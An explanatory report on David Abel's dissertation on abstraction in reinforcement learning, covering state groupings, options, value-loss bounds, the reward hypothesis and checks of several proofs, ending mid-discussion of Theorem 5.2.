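# David Abel's Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning

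## What the thesis requires of a good abstraction

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to make decisions by acting, observing what happens and collecting rewards. Its world usually holds far more detail than its task requires. For example, a hiker returning to camp needs to know which side of the river the camp is on but can ignore the clouds. Abstraction replaces a detailed description of the world with a simpler one that still supports good decisions. State abstraction groups situations that the agent can treat alike, while action abstraction groups small movements into longer behaviours, such as walking to the bridge.

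In his doctoral dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), David Abel asks how learning agents can discover and use good abstractions. Michael Littman supervised the dissertation at Brown University. Most of it reworks joint papers from 2016 to 2020. D. Ellis Hershkowitz co-led the 2016 paper behind chapter 3, on approximate state abstraction. Yuu Jinnai led the work behind chapter 6, on action abstractions that shorten planning, and developed the exploration algorithm in chapter 8 with colleagues. Kavosh Asadi led one of the two papers behind chapter 5, which treats abstraction as compression. The revisions Abel lists up to March 2022 concern typos, notation, references and layout.

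### The decision problem

The thesis models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor γ and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

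A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy in a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect by following it from there. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

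The optimal value V*(s) is the largest of these over the actions. (Abel's printed equation attaches the transition probability only to the future term, which looks like a slip of notation. The form above is the standard one.) No policy can have a value above VMAX, the largest single reward divided by 1 − γ. If the largest reward is 1 and γ = 0.95, VMAX is 20.

Abel illustrates abstraction with a wide hallway, laid out as a grid of N by M cells, with the exit at the far end. If the hallway is 10 cells wide and 30 long, it has 300 states. The agent can step forward, back, left or right. Its only reward is 1 for reaching the last row, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.95, a forward step is worth 1 in the second-to-last row and 0.95^28, or about 0.24, in the first row. A sideways step wastes one move, so it is worth 0.95 times as much as a forward step. These values are the same for all ten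 cells in a row, because sideways position doesn't affect the distance to the exit.

A state abstraction φ is a function that maps each state of the original problem (a ground state) to an abstract state. In the hallway, φ can keep the row number and drop the column, which turns 300 ground states into 30 abstract ones. The environment still runs on the ground states, but the agent receives only the abstract state, so it learns and chooses actions by row alone.

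Planning with the abstraction also requires a smaller model, the abstract MDP. Its rewards and transitions are averages over the ground states in each group, taken with a weighting function w whose weights sum to 1 within the group:

R_φ(s_φ, a) = Σ_{s in s_φ} w(s) R(s, a)

T_φ(s′_φ | s_φ, a) = Σ_{s in s_φ} Σ_{s′ in s′_φ} w(s) T(s′ | s, a)

When φ merges the cells within each row, the weights make no difference, since all ten cells of a row lead to the same next row. They matter if a designer merges only the cells of row 5. In the real hallway, an agent that steps forward from column 3 of row 5 arrives in column 3 of row 6. In the abstract MDP with equal weights, it arrives in each of the ten columns of row 6 with probability one tenth. The model's prediction of the column is wrong, but stepping forward is still the best action. Abel accepts such errors because the model is meant to support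 good decisions, not to reproduce every trajectory.

The thesis abstracts actions using options, a formalism introduced by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh. An option specifies the states where it can start, the policy it follows, and the probability that it stops in each state it reaches. "Walk forward until the exit" is an option that can start in any cell and stops in the last row. Abel defines action abstraction as replacing the agent's original actions with a set of options. The set can include the original actions, since a single step also counts as an option, but each added option gives the agent another choice to evaluate.

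The last part of the thesis combines state and action abstraction through φ-relative options, which can start anywhere in one abstract state and stop when the agent leaves it. If φ divides the hallway into three blocks of ten rows, one such option starts anywhere in the first block and walks forward until the agent enters the second.

### Three requirements

Abel proposes three properties that any abstraction should have, whatever the environment or learning algorithm. They are a starting set, and particular applications may need others, such as safety or reliability.

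The first requirement, D1, is that creating the abstraction should not be prohibitively difficult. The measure of difficulty is a bound on the number of samples or the amount of computation needed.

D2 requires that, once the abstraction exists, planning or learning with it be faster than without it. Planning means working out what to do from a known model, and the standard method in the thesis is value iteration. It starts from arbitrary values and sweeps through the states, replacing each state's value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. State abstraction reduces the computation in each sweep. In the hallway, one sweep evaluates 1,200 state-action pairs without abstraction and 120 after φ has merged the rows. The merging does not change the number of sweeps. If all values start at zero, information about the exit moves back one row per sweep and takes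 29 sweeps to reach the first row, with or without merging. A well-chosen option can reduce the number of sweeps. For example, an option that walks to the exit brings this information to the first row in a single sweep.

For learning, the corresponding measure is sample complexity, the number of steps on which the learner's expected return falls more than a chosen margin ε below the optimum. A PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") algorithm keeps that number polynomial in the size of the problem and the required precision, with probability at least 1 − δ. Abel sometimes uses the size of the abstract model as a stand-in for speed, because most worst-case bounds grow with the number of states. Model size is a reasonable guide to how hard a problem can get, but it is indirect evidence of how quickly a particular learner will improve.

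D3 requires that the agent still be able to find a policy that solves the original problem well. The measure here is value loss, the gap between the optimal policy and the best policy that the abstraction can express. An abstraction has value loss of at most τ if

min_{π_φ} max_s [ V*(s) − V^{π_φ}(s) ] ≤ τ,

where π_φ ranges over all policies that choose actions by abstract state. The maximum over states makes this a strict test, since one ground state with a poor outcome is enough to fail it. Passing it is necessary for good learning but not sufficient. An agent cannot learn a policy that its abstraction cannot express, but it may also fail to find one that the abstraction can express.

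Abel's two-page doctoral summary, *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gives an earlier version of the list with different numbering. There, D1 is fast decision making, D2 is solution quality and D3 is ease of construction. Abel wrote then that no unifying theory met all three or explained how to trade one against another.

### Why any two are easy

It is difficult to meet all the requirements at once, as the thesis shows with three trivial constructions. The identity abstraction leaves all 300 cells of the hallway as they are. It takes no work to create and keeps every policy, so it meets D1 and D3, but it saves no time.

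Abel's example for D1 and D2 collapses the whole problem into one state with one action. This abstraction also takes no effort to create, and it leaves nothing to plan or learn. In the straight hallway it might do no harm, provided the remaining action is the forward step. But if the hallway has a right-angled bend, no single direction gets the agent through both stretches.

The remaining pair, D2 and D3, is easy to satisfy if the problem is solved first. Abel computes the optimal policy, then groups all states that share an optimal action. In the straight hallway, every cell before the exit falls into one group, and the agent only has to step forward. But this abstraction can't save any work on that problem, because building it required the solution.

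This last argument contains an error, although its conclusion stands. Abel writes that the optimal policy of the resulting abstract MDP is guaranteed to be optimal in the original problem. But the thesis also reports a theorem by Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) that grouping states by optimal action does not always preserve the optimal policy. A two-state example shows what can go wrong. In state A, going forward leads to state B with no reward. In state B, going forward ends the episode with a reward of 1. Quitting in either state ends the episode with a reward of 0.6. With γ = 0.9, going forward is optimal in both states, worth 0.9 in A and 1 in B, so the rule merges them.

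If A has a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, going forward in the averaged model earns 0.1 and leads back to the same merged state nine times out of ten. Going forward repeatedly is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.53, while quitting is worth 0.6, so a planner that solves the abstract MDP will quit. Value loss as defined above is still zero, because "go forward" is available in the merged state and the optimal policy can therefore be expressed, even though the planner chooses a different one. According to the same theorem, grouping states only when their Q* values agree for every action avoids this problem. However, that gives 30 groups in the hallway instead of a single group before the exit, and it also requires solving the original MDP first.

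Each of the three requirements can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Abel looks for abstractions that strike an acceptable trade-off among them. The right trade-off may be different for an agent with plenty of data but little time to compute than for one with little data but plenty of time.

### What "bounded" means

Abel describes agents that have limited data, computational resources and perceptual bandwidth. The theory mostly represents these limits as resource use to reduce, both in building an abstraction (D1) and in acting with it (D2). The formal definition of the agent doesn't limit either. In chapter 2, a learning algorithm is roughly any function from a history of experience, however long, to an action, and the agent observes the full state of the world. Even the PAC-MDP guarantee restricts only how mistakes and computation grow with the problem, not how much memory or time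 a given agent has.

Two later chapters come closer to a hard limit. Chapter 5 penalizes the agent for the information its abstract states carry, with a number β that sets the trade-off between compression and performance. But the agent can still keep as much detail as it likes if it accepts the penalty. One problem in chapter 6, which turns out to be computationally hard, is to find the smallest set of options with which value iteration finishes within ℓ sweeps. This sets a deadline, but only for one planning routine, and the sweep count leaves out the work of modelling the options and evaluating the extra choices in each sweep.

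The value loss in D3 measures how far an agent that uses fewer resources falls short of the unrestricted optimum V*. It does not identify the best policy for an agent with a given amount of memory and time. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", started instead from the agent's capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that he wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms have.

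Chapter 2 of the thesis draws in part on Abel's philosophy master's thesis, *Concepts in Bounded Rationality* (2019), and the conclusion refers readers there for a fuller version of an argument that does centre on resource limits. The argument assumes that the worlds of interest follow simple laws that produce complex phenomena, and that the agents of interest have limited resources. A simple model then lets an agent do more useful computation in each time step, and a model that recovers more of the underlying laws should predict better. On this view, abstraction means recovering those laws from the agent's own experience. Abel presents the argument as speculative. It relies heavily on the first assumption, since in a world without simple laws a small model would need little computation but would often be wrong.

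### The reward hypothesis

Everything above assumes that a reward function captures what the agent ought to achieve. Abel makes this assumption explicit by adopting Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. He adds that a more thorough philosophical treatment of the hypothesis would be deeply important, and he later co-authored several papers that supply part of it.

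*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose the hallway has two pillars, one after the other, the agent passes through the same cell between them, and the left and right detours are equally long. The designer accepts passing both pillars on the left or both on the right, but not one on each side. Each route's total is a reward for the first choice plus a discounted reward for the second, so the totals for left-left and right-right have the same sum as those for left-right and right-left. If both acceptable routes earn the highest possible total, both unacceptable routes must earn it too. A reward can favor only the acceptable routes if the state also records the first choice.

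The paper also gives efficient algorithms for the three kinds of task it studies. They determine whether a reward can express the task in a given environment and construct one if it can. These results assume a finite environment that the designer knows precisely, but designers usually know less than this.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies the conditions on goals under which the hypothesis holds, without affirming or refuting it. These conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for describing preferences by expected utility, plus one new axiom. The analysis covers both the agent's own goals and a designer's goals for the agent. A general survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), likewise concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

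By 2024 Abel and his co-authors were stressing what the hypothesis excludes. According to their paper *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, anyone who accepts it can encode only goals that leave no room for incomparability, where two outcomes are neither equally good nor one better than the other, or for incommensurability, where two values share no common scale. The paper still credits the hypothesis with seeding much of the field's progress, but asks researchers to recognize its conditions.

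The 2020 thesis measures value loss against the MDP's reward function, so its theorems hold whether or not that function captures what the designer wanted. An abstraction with zero value loss can still serve the designer badly if the reward function omits something that matters.

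## Grouping states and actions without losing good policies

The value loss in requirement D3 covers only whether a good policy exists over the groups. A planner that solves the abstract MDP can still pick a worse policy, as the example with states A and B showed, so planning there requires a stronger guarantee.

### Exact groupings

Li, Walsh and Littman organized earlier work on state abstraction into five conditions for merging two states. From strictest to loosest, as Abel presents them, they are:

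- Same model: each action earns the same reward in both states and has the same probability of leading to each group.
- Same values under every policy: each action is worth the same in both states, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.
- Same Q*: each action is worth the same in both states if the agent acts optimally afterwards.
- Same best action, with the same value.
- Same best action, whatever its value.

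Any grouping that meets one condition also meets the looser ones. (For the condition on every policy, this is true only of policies that treat merged states alike. Abel's definition also allows a policy that walks forward in column 1 of the hallway and backward in column 2.)

A small example shows how the stricter conditions differ. Let γ = 0.9. State X has one action, which gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode. State Y also has one action, which gives no reward and leads to state Z, where the agent can end the episode with a reward of either 1 or 0. If the agent behaves optimally, the action is worth 0.9 in both X and Y, so grouping by Q* merges them. Grouping by model keeps them apart because their immediate rewards differ. Grouping by values under every policy also keeps them apart, because a policy that chooses the reward of 0 in Z gives Y a value of 0 and X a value of 0.9.

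Li, Walsh and Littman proved that the four stricter conditions preserve the optimal policy. Only the loosest condition, which groups states by best action alone, can lose it, as happened with states A and B. The condition that also compares the value of the best action would have put A and B in separate groups, because going forward was worth 0.9 in A and 1 in B. Abel's summary table gives a value loss of zero for grouping by best action alone, which is correct for the best policy over the groups but not for the policy that planning finds.

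### Grouping states with similar values

Exact matches are rare in irregular problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore relaxed equality to similarity, and chapter 3 of the thesis follows their analysis. Their main grouping merges two states only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. Theorem 3.1 states that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy of the abstract MDP loses at most

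2ε / (1 − γ)²

in any state of the original problem. This bound applies to the policy that planning finds. The proof has three steps:

1. Action values in the abstract MDP stay close to Q*. Consider a process that follows the averaged model for N steps and the original MDP afterwards. Each averaged step adds an error of at most ε, because merged states differ by no more than that, and discounting shrinks the errors from later steps. The total error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ).
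2. A single choice based on the abstract MDP costs little. The abstract MDP may overrate the action it recommends by ε/(1 − γ) and underrate the truly best action by the same amount. Taking the recommended action once and acting optimally afterwards therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The agent makes such a choice at every step. Adding up the discounted costs divides the bound by 1 − γ once more.

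Abel and colleagues note that Marcus Hutter had already reached the same bound by a different proof.

The squared term makes the bound very sensitive to the discount factor. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 8, and the maximum value is 20. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is uninformative because it is 200 and the maximum value is only 100. The bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.025 for γ = 0.95 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95, the values of merged states must therefore differ by less than about an eighth of one percent of the full range.

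Most of this bound comes from planning with an averaged model rather than from the grouping itself. Suppose a designer picks one state in each group and assigns its best action to the whole group. In any other state of the group, that action falls short of the best one by at most 2ε, because the action's value and the optimal value can each differ by up to ε between the two states. The total loss over all steps is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01, this is 0.4 out of 20 when γ = 0.95, and 2 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. A good policy can therefore exist over the groups even when Theorem 3.1 does not guarantee that planning will find it.

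Abel tested the Q* grouping with γ = 0.95. He first computed Q* by dynamic programming, then merged states greedily in a random order and gave the states in each group equal weights. Because this procedure solves the problem before simplifying it, the experiments measure only how much value is lost through compression. They measure value from the initial state, whereas the theorem covers the worst state.

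In Taxi, where the agent picks up passengers and drives them to their destinations, the number of abstract states began to fall at an ε of about 0.02. The policy kept its full value until ε reached 0.025, and further merging reduced it sharply. Abel attributes this drop to the task's dependence on a goal, since the agent earns no reward once the groups hide information it needs to complete the delivery.

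Grouping states did less harm in Minefield, a grid of 10 by 4 cells in which most moves earn a reward of 0.2, moving up in the top row earns 1, and moving onto one of five mines earns 0. As ε grew, the number of states fell while the policy stayed very close to optimal.

The Random problem had 100 states and three actions, each leading to one of two randomly chosen states with equal probability. No two states had identical Q* values, so exact grouping merged none. As ε increased, the number of states and the value of the policy both declined smoothly. Abel attributes this to Random's many near-optimal policies, some of which remain available after merging has removed the best one.

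### Grouping by rewards and transitions

An agent usually doesn't know Q* before it has solved the problem, but it may know or be able to estimate the immediate effects of its actions. Chapter 3 therefore also covers merging states when, for every action, their rewards differ by at most ε_R and their probabilities of reaching each group differ by at most ε_T. The original analysis bounded the gap in Q* between merged states and then applied the Q* result, which gave a bound with (1 − γ)³ in the denominator.

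Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, studied how merging states affects exploration. Abel credits them with catching a mistake in the proof and with a tighter bound. For K groups and rewards between 0 and 1, it is

[2ε_R + 2γε_T(K − 1)] / (1 − γ)².

Abel does not identify the faulty step, but the proof printed in the thesis has a visible flaw. It treats two states as having the same future if they lead to the same group, even when they lead to members of that group with different values. For example, suppose two states are merged, one giving a reward of 0.01 at every step forever and the other giving no reward forever. Their transitions into the group are identical, so the proof puts the difference in Q* at 0.01. With γ = 0.95, the actual difference is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

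With 30 groups, γ = 0.95, identical rewards and an ε_T of 0.0001, the correction lowers the bound on lost value from about 44, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 20, to about 2.2. But an ε_T of 0.001 raises the corrected bound above 20, because errors can add up over all the groups. Ali Taïga and colleagues also proved that for any tolerance between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which planning over such groups fails to find the optimal policy.

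The other two groupings in Theorem 3.1 compare states by each action's share of the total value. The multinomial version divides Q* by its sum over actions, and the Boltzmann version does the same with e raised to the power Q*. These groupings are meant to merge states whose action values have similar proportions but different sizes. But both bounds also assume that the totals are close, which limits this advantage.

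The Boltzmann proof also approximates e^x by 1 + x and drops the error terms. This is accurate only when x is near 0, but Q* can be as large as 20 when γ = 0.95. Suppose three actions have Q* values of 20, 10 and 0 in one state and 20, 0 and 10 in another. The sum of e^(Q*) over the actions is the same in both states, and each action's share of that sum differs by less than 0.00005. The proof's formula therefore limits the gap in Q* to about 0.003, but the actual gap is 10. The printed argument doesn't establish the Boltzmann bound.

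### Combining state groups with options

Adding options complicates the definition of value loss. With ordinary options, what an agent does in row 12 of the hallway may depend on which option it started several steps earlier, so the same cell can have different values. Chapter 9 avoids this by using φ-relative options, each of which stops when the agent leaves its group of states.

A policy over groups assigns one φ-relative option to each group. In a ground state, the agent takes the action that the option assigned to the state's group takes there. The result is an ordinary policy over ground states and original actions, so its value is defined in every ground state. Unlike a policy over groups of states alone, it can take different actions within a group, even a large one. The value loss of the combined abstraction is the largest loss in any ground state under the best policy formed this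 way.

Theorem 9.1 gives four conditions that limit this loss. Three of them compare the available options with the optimal option for each group, which follows the optimal policy until it leaves the group. In the table, n is the number of ground states and rewards are at most 1.

| Class | Condition | Value loss is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Similar Q* | Every group has an option worth within ε_Q of the optimal option, if the agent acts optimally after leaving | ε_Q / (1 − γ) |
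| Similar models | Every group has an option whose expected discounted reward and discounted probability of stopping in each state are within ε_R and ε_T of the optimal option's | (ε_R + nε_T) / (1 − γ)² |
| Similar stopping times and places | Every group has an option whose probability of stopping in any given state after any given number of steps is within τ of the optimal option's | τγn / (1 − γ)² |
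| Approximate homomorphism | The abstract model's one-step rewards and transitions are within ε_r and ε_p of those in the original problem | [2 / (1 − γ)] × [ε_r + γε_p / (2(1 − γ))] |

The bound for similar stopping times and places holds only in problems where the agent's sole reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The other bounds hold in any finite MDP.

If every group has an option within 0.1 of the best and γ = 0.95, the similar-Q* bound gives a loss of at most 2 out of 20. The proof adds up the error from each option and assumes every option may last only one step. If each option ran for at least ten steps, discounting would shrink the later errors much faster, and the same argument would give a loss of at most about 0.25.

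In Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms, Abel gave each room one option that met the similar-Q* condition. All four learning algorithms he tried then found a near-optimal policy with little experience. When he supplied random options instead, learning failed even after a million interactions.

Theorem 9.2 gives a necessary condition. If the total loss is at most η, then from every state in every group, some option must be within η of the optimal one. This condition is weaker than the similar-Q* condition, which is sufficient. At γ = 0.95, a loss of at most 2 requires options within 2 of the best, but the similar-Q* condition guarantees that loss only for options within 0.1.

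The approximate-homomorphism class adapts earlier work by Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto (2004). A homomorphism maps state-action pairs in one MDP to pairs in a smaller one. It can relabel actions state by state, so it can merge mirror-image positions by swapping left and right. Ravindran and Barto bounded the loss from using the abstract MDP's optimal policy when the match is only approximate. The other three proofs in Theorem 9.1 construct a good policy over the options but do not show that planning in an averaged model would find it.

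Abel's version of the homomorphism condition is very demanding because it compares the option's average one-step effect with the effect of every original action, including those the option never takes. Suppose the hallway has three blocks of ten rows, each with an option that walks forward. A backward step from row 11 returns the agent to the first block, while the forward option in the second block leads only to the second or third. The transition discrepancy ε_p is then 2, its largest possible value, and the bound on lost value is at least 760, even though the maximum possible value is 20. The forward options actually lose no value, because walking forward is optimal everywhere.

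### A tighter bound for imperfect models

The similar-models bound is related to the simulation lemma, a standard result on how far errors in a model can distort the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual version greatly overstates this distortion when γ is close to 1. Let ε_T now be the total absolute difference between the true and modelled next-state probabilities, so that the model misplaces at most ε_T/2 of the probability at each step. The usual proof adds a new error of this size at every step, so over a long horizon the sum exceeds 1, the most probability that can be misplaced.

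Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and modelled distributions still overlap. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, which shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value is then at most

1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

They also built two two-state MDPs whose values differ by exactly this amount, so no smaller bound can hold in general. With γ = 0.99, exact rewards and ε_T = 0.1, the maximum possible value is 100, the old bound is 495 and the new one is about 83.

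These figures compare the same policy in two models. A planner that optimizes in the wrong model can lose up to twice as much, so at an ε_T of 0.1 even the new bound doesn't usefully limit its loss. At an ε_T of 0.01, its loss is at most about 66 out of 100.

The same method improves the bound for φ-relative options with similar models. With rewards of at most 1 and the definitions in the table, it becomes

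1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ + (n − 1)ε_T).

For a problem with 300 ground states, γ = 0.95, exact rewards and an ε_T of 0.001, Theorem 9.1 gives an upper bound of 120 on the loss, even though the largest possible loss is 20. Lobel and Parr's newer bound is about 17. Their bound never exceeds the largest possible loss, but losing 17 out of 20 would still be severe.

### Several levels of abstraction

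A designer can repeat the construction by grouping the abstract states and defining new options over them. Theorem 9.3 bounds the loss of the resulting hierarchy under two assumptions:

- Values are consistent between levels. For any policy at one level, its value there and its value at the level below differ by at most κ in every state.
- Policies remain rich enough. Each level can represent a policy whose value is within ℓ of the best policy at the level below.

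With n levels, the total loss is then at most n(κ + ℓ), so the bound grows in proportion to the number of levels. For example, with three levels, κ = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.4, the loss is at most 1.5. This loss is measured in the original problem, so good performance on each subtask does not guarantee that it is small.

Abel considers both assumptions likely to hold for well-chosen abstractions, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose such abstractions. The assumption about consistent values can also rule out harmless groupings. In the last block of the hallway, cells outside the exit row have values from about 0.66 to 1. The abstract state has a single value, so κ must be at least 0.17, even though the forward option is optimal throughout the block. An algorithm that kept κ small would have to split the block into smaller groups.

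### Learning an abstract model for given options

Abel's construction begins with groups of states and defines options to fit them. In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024) began with a fixed set of options and looked for the state information needed to plan with them. Their abstract states are continuous vectors, which suit problems such as robot navigation better than a finite list of groups.

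They call an abstraction dynamics-preserving if the abstract state alone is enough to predict where each option will end and whether it can start. They prove that trajectories simulated in their abstract model have the same distribution as real ones if and only if the abstraction has this property. The value of a policy in an abstract state then equals its average value over the ground states that the abstract state may represent.

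Preserving dynamics is a stricter requirement than preserving good decisions. In the hallway, an option that walks forward ends in the column where it began. An abstraction that drops the column cannot be used to predict the exact cell where the option ends, so it is not dynamics-preserving, although it supports optimal behaviour. But the condition does not constrain the reward function, so the agent can reuse the model for new tasks.

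In practice, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris train the abstraction to keep as much information as possible about the outcome of each option and about which options can start. They tested it in mazes with a simulated four-legged robot and in a Pinball task with pixel images as input, and found that it reduced the experience needed for planning and learning. They relate the information lost in compression to the average squared error in predicted transitions over the states in the training data. Abel instead requires the loss to be small in every state. The average error can be low even when errors are large in states that the agent rarely visited.

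## Finding an abstraction with limited data and computation

The Q* groupings above require a solved problem, so requirement D1 calls for a source of knowledge that takes less data and computation to obtain. The sources tried in Chapters 4 to 6 of the thesis are tasks the agent has already solved, an expert whose choices it can observe and, for options, a complete model of the problem. Some of the theorems do not hold when checked. The passages below marked as checks are original calculations for this report, not published criticism.

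### Groups learned from earlier tasks

In chapter 4, Abel considers an agent that faces a series of tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The tasks share their states and actions but differ in rewards and transitions. The agent solves some of them, groups the states that were interchangeable, and uses those groups in later tasks.

Finding good groups is hard even within one task, because a state can be similar to two others that are not similar to each other. For example, if ε = 0.1 and three states have values of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.16 for their only action, the second state is within ε of both others, but the first and third differ by 0.14. The agent therefore has to choose which similar states to separate. Even-Dar and Mansour showed in 2003 that finding the smallest grouping is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can always do it in polynomial time.

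Abel avoids this by dividing the range of possible values into buckets of width d and grouping two states together if, for every action, their Q* values fall into the same bucket. With d = 0.1, the values 0.02 and 0.08 share a bucket and 0.16 falls into the next. If two states each share their buckets with a third, they also share them with each other, so comparing every pair of states once finds the smallest such grouping. This takes about |S|² comparisons, and the single-task loss bound still applies, with d in place of ε.

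The drawback is that a boundary can separate values as close as 0.09 and 0.11. Within any group of the smallest ε-grouping, the values of one action span at most ε, so when d = ε, at most one boundary can separate them. Each action can therefore at most double the number of groups, and bucketing yields at most 2^|A| times as many groups as the smallest ε-grouping, or 16 times as many with four actions.

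To extend this to many tasks, the agent solves m sampled tasks and records, for each pair of states, the fraction of tasks in which the two were similar. It merges them if the fraction is at least 1 − δ. Theorem 4.5 gives the number of tasks as

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε²,

which ensures that the observed fraction is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here ε is the error in the fraction, not a difference in value.) With δ = ε = 0.1, the agent needs about 300 tasks, and it must solve each one well enough to judge similarity correctly. Hoeffding's inequality, on which the proof relies, would in fact require only half as many.

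Theorem 4.4 bounds the expected loss in a new task by (1 − 3δ)τ + 3δVMAX, where τ is the loss the same kind of grouping causes in a single task. (The thesis prints an extra ε in front of the first term, which its proof does not support.) With δ = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 30% of VMAX even if τ is zero. Abel therefore warns that δ must be chosen carefully.

These results have three problems. First, the sample bound covers only one pair of states at a time, but the 300-cell hallway has 44,850 pairs. The same formula requires about 1,370 solved tasks to estimate all the pairs accurately at once with 90% probability.

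The merging rule also lacks transitivity, the property that made bucketing easy. Suppose states A and B share buckets in tasks 1 to 9 out of ten, and B and C share buckets in tasks 2 to 10. Both pairs pass the 90% test, but A and C may share buckets in only eight tasks. A procedure that joins groups whenever one pair passes will put all three states together, and longer chains can join states that never share a bucket.

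The loss bound fails when different pairs of states are wrongly merged in different tasks. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks and a route with ten junctions. At each junction, the agent lands at random in one of two states. These require the same action in nine tasks and opposite actions in the tenth, which is a different task for each junction. A wrong action leads to a trap with no further reward. Every pair agrees in 90% of tasks, so the rule merges all ten pairs. But each task contains one junction where any policy over the groups chooses the wrong action half the time. If the end of the route gives a reward of 1 per step forever and γ = 0.99, the optimal value at the start is about 90 and the agent loses about 45 in every task. Theorem 4.4 allows a loss of at most 30, since τ is zero. Its proof only covers the chance that a single state is grouped incorrectly, but the agent has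 to get through all ten junctions.

### Groups learned from a demonstrator

Chapter 5 replaces the solved tasks with an expert whose action probabilities the agent can look up in any state. It uses a method from the theory of data compression to study how few abstract states the agent needs to act about as well as the expert.

Rate-distortion theory studies codes that discard part of a message. The rate of a code is the mutual information I(X; X̃) between the original X and the compressed version X̃, or the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. The distortion d(x, x̃) measures the damage. The best compromise minimizes

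I(X; X̃) + β E[d(X, X̃)],

where a larger β puts more weight on avoiding damage. For a given distortion measure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the optimum by alternating between two updates: how often the code uses each compressed version, and how likely each message is to map to each version.

The information bottleneck, due to Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, defines what counts as damage through a second variable Y that the compressed version should help predict. In Abel's adaptation, X is the current state, X̃ is the group that state belongs to, and Y is the expert's action.

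Abel would like to minimize the number of groups plus β times the average value lost relative to the expert. His algorithm, Deterministic Information Bottleneck for State abstraction (DIBS), minimizes a more tractable quantity:

H(S_φ) + β E[D_KL(π_E(· | s) ‖ π_φ(· | φ(s)))]

H(S_φ) is the entropy of the groups, roughly the average number of bits needed to identify the current group. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's policy π_E and the group's policy π_φ. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π_φ gives low probability to actions that the expert favours. The average weights each state by how often the expert visits it.

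DIBS begins with random groups and repeats three steps until little changes:

1. Move each state to the group with the highest value of log ρ(group) − β D_KL, where ρ is the group's share of the expert's visits and D_KL compares the expert's policy in that state with the group's policy.
2. Recompute each group's share of visits.
3. Set each group's policy to the average of the expert's policies in its states, weighted by visits.

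The first term in step 1 draws states towards already popular groups, and a group that loses all its states never regains any. The loop stops at a local minimum that depends on the random start.

Abel tested DIBS in an 11-by-11 version of Four Rooms, with γ = 0.99 and an expert that followed the optimal policy except for a random action 5% of the time. Across 500 runs with β between 0 and 4, the average number of groups grew with β. With one group, the policy's value was about 0.45 below the expert's, and with two it nearly matched the expert's. The policy improved quickly until β reached 1 and hardly at all after that. A variant with probabilistic groups barely improved until β = 1, which Abel attributes to a harder search.

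A check of the objective suggests a simpler explanation. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the KL term equals the uncertainty about that action that remains once the group is known. Removing one bit of this uncertainty adds at least one bit of entropy. Splitting groups therefore cannot improve the objective when β is below 1, and one group per action is optimal when β is above 1. The expert's 5% randomness raises this threshold only slightly. Raising β further should add no groups, because merging states with identical action probabilities always lowers the entropy without changing the KL term. The many groups that DIBS kept at β = 20 must come from its local search.

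Abel also gave the groups to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q* from experience, and averaged 25 runs for each of several values of β from 0.01 to 100. After 100 episodes, the agent with β = 1 had earned the most reward. By 1,000 episodes, Q-learning without abstraction had overtaken the others, because only it could keep improving towards the optimal policy.

### Does matching the expert protect value?

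Theorem 5.2 is meant to show that minimizing the DIBS objective also limits the number of groups and the value lost, which are the quantities Abel cares about. It depends on Lemma 5.2, according to which an average KL divergence of k reduces value by at most √(2k) × VMAX.

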